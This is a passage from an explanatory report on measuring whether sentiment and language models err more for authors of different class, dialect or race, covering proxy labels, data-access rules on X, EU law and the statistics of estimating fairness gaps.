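Even if all these gaps are real, scripted speech is weak evidence about tweets. Scriptwriters decide how characters of different classes should sound, and may exaggerate. Cercas Curry and colleagues picked highly rated, realistic shows to limit this problem, and linguists have praised *The Wire* for its authentic speech. But the study's text came from subtitles, so the subtitlers chose the spelling. Spoken dialogue also can't show typos, emojis, hashtags or silent plural endings, which are one of the clearest differences between French neighbourhoods.

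### How people of different status write to chatbots

In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) avoid some of these problems by using text from real people who described their own status. They surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and the US and collected 6,482 of their requests to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, and the researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

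Requests averaged 27.0 words among lower-class participants, 22.3 among middle-class participants and 18.4 among upper-class participants. Lower-class participants' wording was also slightly more concrete, scoring 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.57 for the upper class. They said "hello" or "thank you" a little more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract gives it some prominence.

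The topics differed more visibly than the style. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants asked about investments. This could matter for sentiment analysis, since a model trained mostly on investors' upbeat posts about loans and rent might misclassify posts about the same things from people struggling to pay. Bassignana and colleagues studied how people write, and did not test this possibility or whether the chatbots gave worse answers to anyone.

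Upper-class participants also used chatbots more often, so a company that uses real conversations to improve its models will tend to collect more from people of higher status.

### The closest thing to a direct test

In the same paper, Bassignana and colleagues wrote that no benchmark existed for measuring how differences in status affect language systems. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) and *Fair Enough* (2023) report results by "economic status", but their label records whether a person comes from a wealthy country, judging by the first sentence of an online biography, so a surgeon from Lagos would count as poorer than a cleaner from Oslo. The task with this label is to predict people's occupations. The 2022 paper's sentiment data, the Moji tweets, have only a dialect label.

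Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this question in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*. They used written answers from 8,395 people who had reported their income and education, and trained models to predict traits such as anxiety about seeing a doctor and skill with medical numbers. But they always combined income with gender, for example comparing lower-income women with higher-income men, so the results can't show the effect of income alone. Their sentiment data recorded only gender and age, and their hate-speech tweets only gender, race and age.

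Their results do suggest that the size of any gap depends on the task. They measured how often a model gave one group a high score relative to another, and adjusted this for the groups' real scores, so 1 means no bias. They compared older, poorer, less educated, non-white women with younger, richer, more educated white men. For a BERT model, the ratio was 1.04 for anxiety and 3.23 for skill with numbers. Anxiety is much closer to sentiment than skill with numbers is, so the 1.04 is mildly reassuring. But the ratio only compares how often each group gets high scores, so errors that cancel out may not show up.

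Someone could run a better test on existing data. *Constructing a Psychometric Testbed for Fair Natural Language Processing* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey behind those answers. Of its 8,502 participants, 62.7% had incomes below $55,000, which gives income groups of roughly 5,300 and 3,200 people. Telling 75% accuracy from 80% requires only 1,090 per group. The participants filled in questionnaires about their own anxiety, so no annotator had to guess how they felt. Abbasi and colleagues published the data but reported fairness only by race.

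A test on real posts would be even better than one on survey answers. The study of gender by Smirnov and colleagues is a good example to follow, because people tagged their own moods and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. A platform with mood tags would only have to ask its users about income or education as well.

### Why researchers seldom check

For *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024), Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy searched the main archive of language-technology papers for work on class. They found 78 papers with relevant words in the title or abstract, but only about 20 engaged with the subject. Of those, nine measured class by income, five by education and one by restaurant prices.

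Measuring class properly takes at least four questions, and many people consider it rude to ask about salaries. The answers may also conflict, since a doctoral student, for example, can have a lot of education and very little money. A model could be less accurate for people with little education but not for people with low incomes, so anyone reporting a fairness check has to say which they measured.

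Social-media profiles are a poor source of data on writers' income and class. Few people state their income, and those who mention a job tend to have a prestigious one, so a sample of people with stated occupations would have too many lawyers and too few cleaners.

### What a neighbourhood average hides

Researchers often use the average income of a writer's neighbourhood in place of the writer's own, as both Twitter studies did. This mislabels anyone much richer or poorer than their neighbours.

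Suppose a model is right about 70% of posts by people with low incomes and 80% of posts by everyone else. In a poorer neighbourhood 65% of the authors have low incomes, and in a richer one 35% do. A researcher who knows only each neighbourhood's average income labels everyone in the poorer one "low income" and everyone in the richer one "high income", and so mislabels 35% of the authors in each.

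| | Low-income authors | Other authors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer neighbourhood | 65% | 35% | 73.5% |
| Richer neighbourhood | 35% | 65% | 76.5% |

Like ethnic labels that stand in for culture, the imprecise neighbourhood labels shrink the measured gap, here from 10 points to 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, the researcher would need about 3,260 posts per group, compared with about 290 for the full gap with the true labels.

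X users may not be typical of their neighbourhood either, since poorer Americans are less likely to use X. At the rates in Pew's 2026 survey (14% in the lowest income bracket and 24% in the highest), if 65% of a neighbourhood's residents had low incomes, only about 52% of its X users would, so the "low income" label would be wrong for almost half of them.

Neighbourhood labels can also make a class gap appear where none exists. Suppose income makes no difference, but the model is right on 70% of posts in African American English (AAE) and 80% of others. If 40% of posts in the poorer neighbourhood and 10% in the richer one are in AAE, the measured accuracies are 76% and 79%. The gap is again 3 points, and no one could tell from the neighbourhood figures whether income or dialect had caused it. The same problem applies to the Los Angeles neighbourhoods where models predicted more anger, since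 they may have differed in income as well as dialect.

### Separating class from dialect and race

The most direct solution is to compare people who differ in income but write in the same dialect. For example, a tester could collect 545 posts from each of four groups: AAE speakers with low and high incomes, and mainstream English speakers with low and high incomes. The total, 2,180 posts, is the same as for a single comparison, and each comparison (by income or by dialect) still has 1,090 posts on each side. The tester would need about four times as many posts to test whether the income gap is 5 points wider in one dialect than in the other.

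Finding enough writers for each of the four groups is the hard part. If most AAE speakers in the data have low incomes, a random sample will contain few with high incomes, and the tester will have to look for them specifically. A statistical model that includes both income and dialect can use an uneven sample, but it needs more data when the two are correlated. Estimating the effect of income equally well takes about a third more data at a correlation of 0.5 than with no correlation, and 2.8 times as much at 0.8.

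Adding race as a third factor would double the number of groups to eight. It would be easier to start by comparing richer and poorer authors of the same race who all write mainstream English. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than race or dialect, such as topics, spelling or age.

How the tester measures language also matters. In the British tweets, LanguageTool flagged missing verbs, as in "he going", 58,775 times, making them one of the most common "mistakes". But leaving out "is" is a regular feature of AAE and some other dialects. A study that treats such forms as careless grammar and links them to income may have measured dialect rather than carelessness.

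Holding dialect constant can hide a real gap in accuracy, however. If people with low incomes are more likely to write in a dialect that the model misreads, then the model is less accurate for them. Adjusting for dialect would remove that gap from the results, but the model would still make the same errors. A health department that sends outreach workers to communities with negative tweets should look at the unadjusted gap first, because errors will send workers to the wrong places whatever causes them. The adjusted gap is more useful to the developers, who have to decide whether to collect more text in the dialect or more posts about debt and rent.

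## Why are authors' group labels missing, and who may collect or infer them?

X does not ask users about their race, dialect or income, and few users volunteer this information. Researchers comparing a model's errors between groups therefore have to ask authors for their group labels or infer them. X's terms forbid some of these inferences, and European law restricts some labels even when authors supply them. These rules mostly don't cover dialect and income, but a dialect label can come close to a racial one.

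### Why companies seldom have the labels

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports how 38 people who work on or near fairness at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, described the data they could get. Nearly all who gathered their own data had age and gender, but few had race unless they worked in hiring, health care or, occasionally, finance. A product manager in social media said that colleagues ask "Where's race?" at every assessment.

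Privacy law was one reason the labels were missing, but companies were also protecting themselves from lawsuits. Several interviewees explained that a company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be easier to sue than one that never looked. Users were suspicious too. When one social-media team asked people to share more about themselves to help make search results more diverse, they refused and wondered what the company would then stop showing them.

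Group labels are missing partly because of policy. US law requires mortgage lenders to record their customers' demographic details but mostly bars lenders from recording them for other kinds of credit.

### What access to X costs

In 2023, Twitter ended researchers' free access to its API, the channel through which software requests data. X closed the rest of its free plan in February 2026, except for apps that serve the public good, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that the developer terms changed in April, and that payment by use replaced flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000.

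X now charges half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile, so a small check is cheap. The 2,180 tweets needed to tell 75% accuracy from 80% would cost about $11, or $33 with the authors' profiles. If AAE speakers write 5% of tweets, a researcher would have to buy about 21,800 random tweets to get the 1,090 needed from them, which would cost $109.

Collecting 59.2 million tweets to build a new tool, as many as TwitterAAE used, would cost $296,000 today. It would also take 20 months, because X caps this plan at three million posts a month and sells larger volumes only through its Enterprise plan. X requires the Enterprise plan for government use, so a health department would need it for even a small check.

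### Sharing, training and publishing

Under X's *Developer Policy*, researchers who have bought posts should generally share only post or user IDs, and recipients must download the posts again. Anyone who stores posts must also delete any post its author deletes and any location tag its author removes. A published test set therefore shrinks over time, possibly faster for one group than another. X's rules for academics are inconsistent, because its *Restricted use cases* page lets them share unlimited IDs for non-commercial research, while the *Developer Policy* requires X's written approval.

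X also bars developers from publishing research that uses its data to identify posts that break its rules, unless it agrees in writing. This could cover a test of a hate-speech detector, though probably not one of a sentiment model. Another rule forbids training models on X's data, except for X's own model, Grok. One page applies the ban only to "foundation or frontier" models, while another applies it to machine learning in general. Under the broader version, a team that found its classifier misread AAE tweets could not retrain it on new ones.

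### What X lets researchers infer

X forbids developers from inferring details such as a user's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, politics or "negative financial status", or from storing such inferences. It allows aggregate analysis if developers store no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs.

Dialect is not on the list, and a high dialect score is not a racial label. But TwitterAAE learned its word lists from the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, so collecting the accounts it rates as AAE would produce a rough list of Black users. Scoring posts rather than accounts is safer.

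A separate rule affects neighbourhood labels. X's policy forbids developers to separate locations from posts to show where people have been over time. Levy Abitbol et al. and Blodgett et al. both combined each user's locations over time, which would probably break the current terms.

To stay within the aggregate exception, a researcher could take one tweet per author, score its dialect, record whether the model was right, add the result to a table of totals and discard the tweet. Nobody could then recheck the labels or correct a mistake in the dialect scores.

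### Which labels count as sensitive in Europe

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the protection applies to inferring such data as well as collecting it. Age and sex are not on the list, which helps explain why Andrus and colleagues found them much easier to get than race.

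| Label | X's ban on inference | GDPR special category |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| Country | Not listed | Not listed |
| Dialect | Not listed, but may reveal ethnicity | Not listed, but may reveal ethnicity |
| Low income or debt | Probably | No |
| High income, education, occupation | No | No |

Whoever records a label marked "no" in the last column still needs an ordinary legal basis, because details such as someone's income are personal data.

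The simplest exception for special categories is explicit consent, which is hard to get from thousands of strangers. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) mentions another exception, for research in the public interest. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) suggested that removing bias might itself count as a "substantial public interest", a further ground in Article 9, and the EU has since written that view into law.

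### The AI Act's exception for finding bias

The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, replaced that provision with Article 4a. The new article extends the permission to the providers of other AI systems and to "deployers", the organisations that use them. This extension matters here because a sentiment model that counts opinions in tweets would probably not be high-risk.

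Six conditions apply.

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
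6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A health department that uses a model to decide which communities to send staff to could show this more easily than a company measuring reactions to a new soft drink. EU data protection authorities urged in January that such use remain strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes those words.

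Under the first condition, the department would have to explain why matched pairs or machine-converted dialect were not enough. It could say that artificial pairs can't show how often the model makes errors on what people actually write. The fourth and fifth conditions are more restrictive, because they seem to rule out a shared benchmark with ethnic labels. An academic who tests someone else's model may be neither its provider nor its deployer, and would then have to rely on consent or the research exception.

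The article permits checks but does not require them. It also does not override contracts, so a team in Europe could have a legal basis for inferring ethnicity and still lose access to X for doing so.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, including risks to fundamental rights. Researchers can apply for public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. X exempts researchers with this access from its limits on sharing, and refers them to the act's procedures and X's developer agreement.

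A study of whether biased moderation silences dialect speakers would fit the article's purpose well, but a study of errors in a health department's sentiment model might not, because the platform did not create that risk. Even a successful applicant would get posts without group labels, because X never recorded its users' dialects or incomes.

### The case for measuring

Andrus and colleagues interviewed a hospital team whose model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. The team found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection. If the team had deleted the language field to avoid discrimination, the prediction would have looked neutral, but patients would still have lacked that information.

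Withholding group labels from a model does not stop it from treating groups differently. The Moji experiments showed that sentiment models can pick up dialect from wording alone. If a company has no labels, people outside it may be the only ones to notice the unequal treatment, often after it has done harm. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals report shocking failures and the company hurriedly changes it. With sentiment analysis, even that cycle may not start, because people will never know that a health department counted their harmless tweets as hostile.

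Measuring unfairness does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. Andrus and colleagues say they do not want simply to lower the barriers to collecting this data. They recommend that, before collecting it, an organisation decide what it wants to achieve and give someone the power to act on the results.

### The case against labelling people

Andrus and Villeneuve's most serious objection is that data collected for fairness checks can serve other purposes. Government agencies increasingly request companies' data, and records of origin or language can help identify people for deportation. Even honest organisations find new uses for what they have. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation, then used it in 2020 to decide whom to send home during the pandemic. People also change what they say when they feel watched. Far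 fewer Grindr users stated their HIV status after it emerged that the dating app had shared this information with analytics firms.

A second objection would remain even if nobody leaked or misused the data. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that software that assigns people one fixed category takes away their say in who they are. A person may identify with one race, tick a different box on a form and look to strangers like a member of a third, and these can change with time and place. Broad categories can also hide the people a fairness check is meant to protect. For example, a common US method guesses race from surname and postcode using six census groups, so it puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, however different their circumstances.

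Refusing to infer labels protects people less than it used to, because others can now infer them easily. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave language models only X usernames and asked for each person's age, gender, politics and socioeconomic status. The models looked up the profiles and often answered correctly. The team wants AI companies to block this in public products but keep it available to verified researchers. A stored list of inferred labels would still add to the danger, because it would save a malicious user the work and seem more credible coming from a researcher.

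The two sides disagree less about sentiment checks than about fairness work in general. A check requires a count of the model's errors in each group, but nobody has to keep a list of who belongs to which group. This answers much of the objection about exposure but not the one about identity, because someone still has to sort the authors, if only briefly. For dialect, a tester can sort posts by their grammar without classifying the people who wrote them. That is rarely possible for culture and class, where the respectful method is to ask authors which group they belong to.

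### Asking volunteers

Volunteers can supply their own labels, and their express consent also satisfies X's rule against linking accounts to outside information. In 2018 Mosleh and colleagues recruited 2,010 people through Prolific, a site for paid surveys. The participants reported their socioeconomic status and shared their Twitter names, of which 1,901 appeared valid. Dividing these people into a richer and a poorer half and taking one tweet from each person would give about 950 tweets per group, close to the 1,090 needed to detect a five-point gap in accuracy. The sample would not work for AAE, since only 18% of the participants lived in the US.

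Volunteers may differ from other users. People who distrust institutions are less likely to sign up, and if they also write differently, the check will miss the model's errors on their posts. Andrus and colleagues interviewed a health-care manager who compared giving data to giving blood, which takes effort and a reason to trust whoever asks. Another interviewee thought organisations should give people at least a summary of the results in return.

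Consent can also become less meaningful as time passes and researchers reuse data. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the usernames of Mosleh's participants to language models seven years later. An ethics board had waived the requirement for new consent, and the team argues that the models' guesses revealed nothing that participants had not already reported. Andrus and Villeneuve would prefer researchers to check in with people about new uses of their data.

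### Trusted third parties and published totals

A separate body can hold the labels, run the check and return only the error rates. Some US lenders do this internally. A compliance team with access to the labels tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates, while the engineers never see anyone's race. This protects customers, but the engineers learn little about what went wrong. An outside body would also have to decide which groups to compare, and the arrangement might lead a company to stop thinking about the question. Sending ethnic data to an outside body could also breach the fourth condition of Article 4a, so in Europe the body may have to collect the labels itself, with consent.

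Whoever runs the check can publish totals instead of labelled posts. A post ID leads straight to its author, so a file listing a dialect or income beside each ID would expose everyone in it. Some people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that estimating only a group's share of a dataset would also ease the concern about dignity.

Totals can still reveal information about individuals when a group is very small. Differential privacy adds a little random noise to published figures to hide whether a particular person is in the data. If the noise changes a count of false positives by three, the false-positive rate changes by 0.3 percentage points in a group with 965 harmless tweets and by 25 points in a group with 12. For very small groups, a tester may have to choose between a figure that exposes people and one that is too noisy to use.

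## How far can guessed group labels be trusted?

A proxy label is a guess at an author's group based on other information about them. Using proxy labels can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is, or make one appear where none exists. Researchers can't use the proxy's accuracy to predict which will happen. The guesses are much more useful when some authors also report their own group, because their answers show where the proxy is wrong.

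### Four ways to guess an author's group

Wording is the easiest clue to use, since every post has some. TwitterAAE and dialect density scores both work this way.

Names and addresses are the usual clues outside social media. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines US census figures on surnames and places:

probability of a race ∝ (share of people with this surname who are of that race) × (share of that race's population who live in this area).

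Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Someone with that surname who lives there is then 80% likely to be Black. This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other. US regulators used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) write in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that Meta has predicted race from postcodes to check its products and that Twitter did something similar.

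Social-media profiles can include names, photographs, biographies and stated home towns. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, used names and pictures to estimate the age and sex of Twitter users. But BISG needs a surname and an address, so it can't be used on a profile that has only a nickname.

A language model can also guess a writer's group from whatever text it receives. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested this in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), using 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey by the polling company YouGov. They showed three models single posts and asked about the person who wrote each one. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered, and was right about race 79% of the time.

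A program that always answered "White" would have done equally well, because 79% of the panel was white. Claude correctly labelled 96% of white authors but only 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and at most 3% of other authors. The guesses contained a little information, since Claude labelled 17% of Black authors Black but at most 4% of white authors. But a fairness check that relied on them would put five out of six Black authors in the wrong group. On gender, Claude was right 69% of the time, against 54% for always giving the more common answer. It barely beat that baseline on political ideology and did no better on the other six traits.

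Alizadeh and colleagues got better guesses from language models that could look up whole profiles. Claude was given only one post, and the posts averaged 92 characters.

### How random mistakes shrink a gap

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless posts, members of group A wrote 100. A sentiment model wrongly marks 30% of group A's posts and 10% of everyone else's as negative, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. A proxy for group membership correctly labels 80% of group A's posts and 95% of the rest, and its errors are independent of the model's.

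| | Labelled "A" | Labelled "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by group A | 80 | 20 |
| Posts by others | 45 | 855 |
| Wrongly marked negative | 28.5 | 91.5 |
| Measured false positive rate | 22.8% | 10.5% |

The proxy labels 935 of the 1,000 posts correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%. Yet the measured gap is only 12.3 points, because more than a third of the posts labelled "A" come from people outside that group, whose lower error rate lowers the average.

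When the two sets of mistakes are unrelated within each group, the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" labels that are right + share of "not A" labels that are right − 1).

A true gap of 20 points would appear here as 20 × (0.640 + 0.977 − 1), or 12.3 points. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula. A health department that tolerates gaps of up to 5 points could easily accept a model with a true gap of 8, because that gap would appear as 4.9.

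The problem is worse for rarer groups. If group A wrote only 1% of posts, and a proxy correctly labeled 95% of group A's posts and 95% of everyone else's, only 16% of the posts it labeled "A" would come from group A. A 20-point gap between group A and everyone else would then look like 3 points.

So when the group is small, keeping outsiders out matters more than finding every member. Suppose a proxy finds only 35 of group A's 100 posts but never labels anyone else's post as A. It makes 65 mistakes, as before, so it is also 93.5% accurate, but it measures a gap of 18.7 points, close to the true one. A proxy that found all 100 posts and wrongly added 65 others would measure 12.1 points. Awasthi and colleagues prove a related result for two groups of equal size. If the proxy's mistakes are fixed in number and unrelated to the model's, the proxy estimates the gap best when all its mistakes are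 on posts from one group.

This seems to favor cautious proxies, but only because the formula assumes that the members a proxy finds are typical of their group, which may well be false for dialect.

### How a proxy can exaggerate a gap

Now suppose that half of group A writes in a dialect, and the model wrongly marks 50% of their harmless posts as negative. The other half writes in mainstream English, and the model's error rate for them is 10%, the same as for everyone outside the group. Group A's overall error rate is still 30%, and the true gap is still 20 points.

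A proxy that recognises the dialect perfectly labels 50 of the group's posts "A" and misses the other 50. The error rate is 50% among the posts labelled "A" and 10% among the rest, so the measured gap is 40 points, twice the true gap. This proxy is 95% accurate, more accurate than the one that shrank the gap to 12.3 points.

The 40-point gap correctly measures how much worse the model does on posts in the dialect, and is wrong only as a statement about group A. Much of the research on AAE is about the wording of posts, so this problem arises only if someone reads its results as error rates for Black authors or for all posts by AAE speakers, including those not written in AAE.

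In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain how guessed group labels can exaggerate a disparity, using the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the poor one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants (the paper calls the races *a* and *b*). The lender therefore approves 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assumes that everyone belongs to the majority race of their neighbourhood will calculate approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

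The team then tested this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract, an area smaller than most postcodes. It exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. The proxy mainly identified Black and Hispanic applicants who lived among people of their own group, and they were less likely to get a loan than those who lived elsewhere.

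The size of the exaggeration also depended on an arbitrary cut-off. When the researchers assigned a race only if the proxy gave it a probability of at least 90%, the exaggeration was greater than with a 50% cut-off, and 63% of applications had no label, compared with 6.5%. The stricter cut-off made the labels more reliable but the labelled people less typical. Checks that use TwitterAAE may have the same problem, because its two groups come from opposite ends of the range. If a model's errors increase with the amount of AAE in a tweet, comparing the two extremes will overstate the gap for ordinary AAE speakers.

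### Counting people in fractions

Chen and colleagues suggest weighting applicants by probability instead of using a cut-off, so someone who is 70% likely to be white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one. In the example with two neighbourhoods, this gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%.

The fractional method works when a lender treats neighbours of different races alike. In the real mortgage data, white applicants were more likely to get a loan than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. The method can't detect differences between neighbours, so it understated the racial gaps in loan approval.

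A sentiment model that sees only the text has an advantage here because it must give identical posts the same label, whoever wrote them. If a proxy gave the true probability that a given wording comes from group A, fractional counting would correctly estimate how often the model marks each group's posts as negative.

Fractional counting might still get the error rates wrong. The same label for "slightly disappointing" can be right for one author and wrong for another, but fractional counting splits the error between both groups in proportion. This could hide the misreadings that a check on cultural groups is meant to find.

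### Using wording twice

Guessing a user's group from their wording is especially problematic because the sentiment model uses the same words. If a particular word affects both the guess and the sentiment score, their errors will coincide.

The dialect score in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* counts the n-word, so a tweet by someone who uses the word but doesn't speak AAE gets a higher score. That tweet is also more likely to get a false anger label, which adds to the measured gap for AAE. Pagan and colleagues describe this kind of inference as "noisy and potentially circular".

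This circularity also affects explanations of errors. Suppose a tester uses AAE features to sort tweets, finds more errors in the AAE set, and concludes that the features cause the errors because nearly all the tweets the model misreads in that set contain them. Nearly all the tweets it reads correctly in that set contain them too, because the tester used those features to select the tweets. Matched pairs can avoid this problem.

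A proxy based on dialect also cannot show that a model misreads posts the group's members write in mainstream English, because it counts those posts as the comparison group's. If members of group A had a dry sense of humour that the model classified as hostile, the errors on their jokes in mainstream English would raise the comparison group's error rate and make the gap look smaller.

### What happened when researchers knew the true race

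Insurance data provide a good test of both kinds of distortion. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. The team matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code (a US postcode), then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and location, using an extension of BISG.

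The proxy labelled 81% of voters correctly. The paper gives the accuracy for Black voters as 73.9%, but this is the share of voters labelled Black who had said they were Black. The proxy correctly labelled only 65% of all voters who had said they were Black, and it labelled 140,000 of the rest white.

The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month.

| | Stated race | Guessed race, mixing only | Guessed race |
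|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

To calculate the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's stated race, then compared the guessed groups. This shows what would happen if the proxy's mistakes only mixed the groups together. All three gaps shrank, as the simple formula predicts.

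With the actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters was 29% too large. The premiums were for otherwise identical drivers with identical cars, so they could differ only by ZIP code, age and gender. Location therefore affected both the premium and the guess about race, much as wording can affect both a sentiment label and a guess about dialect. Errors in the guesses were also correlated with the ZIP code's racial make-up, and they remained correlated with premiums after the team controlled for that make-up and for local income, poverty and unemployment.

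Guessed race still exaggerated the gap for Black voters after the researchers adjusted the premiums for age, gender and the same three economic measures. The gap was $2.27 by guessed race and $1.74 by stated race. With guessed race, the Hispanic gap was slightly too small before these adjustments and slightly too large after them. An auditor with only the guesses could not have known whether a given gap was too small or too large.

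Choosing the most accurate proxy doesn't solve this. Awasthi and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes in standard US census records and found a true gap of 11.5 percentage points between how often it recognised high earners of one gender and of the other. They also trained seven programs to guess gender from the rest of the record. The table shows five of them.

| Program that guessed gender | Accuracy (%) | Estimated gap (points) |
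|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all information | 84.3 | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| Small neural network | 83.4 | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three items only | 82.7 | 12.0 |

The least accurate program, which guessed group labels from only marital status, occupation and family relationship, gave the estimate closest to the true gap. A program that was one point more accurate gave an estimate nearly twice the true gap. The team also constructed an artificial case in which the true gap is zero but the most accurate possible proxy gives an estimate of 100 points.

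### What a survey-linked panel can show

Researchers with a survey-linked panel don't have to guess group labels, because its members describe themselves and let researchers connect their answers to their posts. Pagan and colleagues used their panel mainly to study whose posts language models recommend. They repeatedly gave each of three models 100 posts and had it pick ten. They varied the instructions, for example asking for "engaging" or "controversial" posts, and also varied how much information they gave the model about each post and its author.

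Even when given only the text, the models recommended some groups' posts more than others'. Authors aged 65 or over made up a share of recommended posts 3.5 percentage points higher than their share of rejected posts, while for those aged 25 to 34 it was 2.7 points lower. All three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Black people made up 8.6% of the panel, so the gap is very roughly a fifth to a third of their share. The models favoured posts by people on the political left and right over posts by those in the centre.

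Much of this came from what people wrote about. The models favored long, negative and opinionated posts, and especially posts about news and social issues. These topics accounted for 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by the youngest. After the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, Black authors' disadvantage remained statistically significant only for Claude. Including likes, reposts and follower counts generally made the existing differences larger. Giving the models the authors' race, income and other traits made little further difference.

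The panel members had stated their race, so the team could ask how much of the difference was due to wording. If it had guessed race from the same posts, the race labels would themselves have depended on wording. But the team measured the posts' tone with VADER, the word list described earlier. If VADER misreads some groups more than others, adjusting for its scores won't fully remove the effect of tone.

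The experiment did not test accuracy, since a recommendation isn't right or wrong in the way a sentiment label is. But the panel could be used to test accuracy, including the missing comparison by income. About 204 of its members earned under $30,000 and 206 earned $100,000 or more, with an average of ten posts each. If a model's errors on posts by the same author had a correlation of 0.2, labelling those 4,100 posts for sentiment would give an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap of about 6 points between the two groups.

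Race would be harder because the panel has only 86 Black, 52 Hispanic and 17 Asian members. Its members are also older and more centrist than Twitter users as a whole. Pagan and colleagues can't publish the posts under their ethics approval, so other teams would have to work with them or recruit their own panel.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

A tester who has only guessed group labels can still calculate the range of possible gaps between groups, using the method in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

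Suppose 30% of authors in an area belong to a group, each author has one post, and a model flags 20% of all posts. Nobody knows which authors are in the group. If none of the flagged posts are theirs, the model flags 0% of the group's posts and 29% of everyone else's. If all of them are, it flags 67% of the group's posts (20 out of every 30) and 0% of everyone else's. The gap could therefore be anything from 29 percentage points in the group's favour to 67 points against it.

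In general, if a share *g* of the posts in an area comes from the group and the model flags a share *f*, then the share that is both from the group and flagged lies between

the larger of 0 and *g* + *f* − 1, and the smaller of *g* and *f*.

The tester does this for every area, adds up the lowest values and the highest values separately, and divides each total by the size of the group. The same calculation works if the tester groups posts by similar dialect scores instead of by area. For false positive rates, a tester who has labels showing which posts are harmless could use only those posts.

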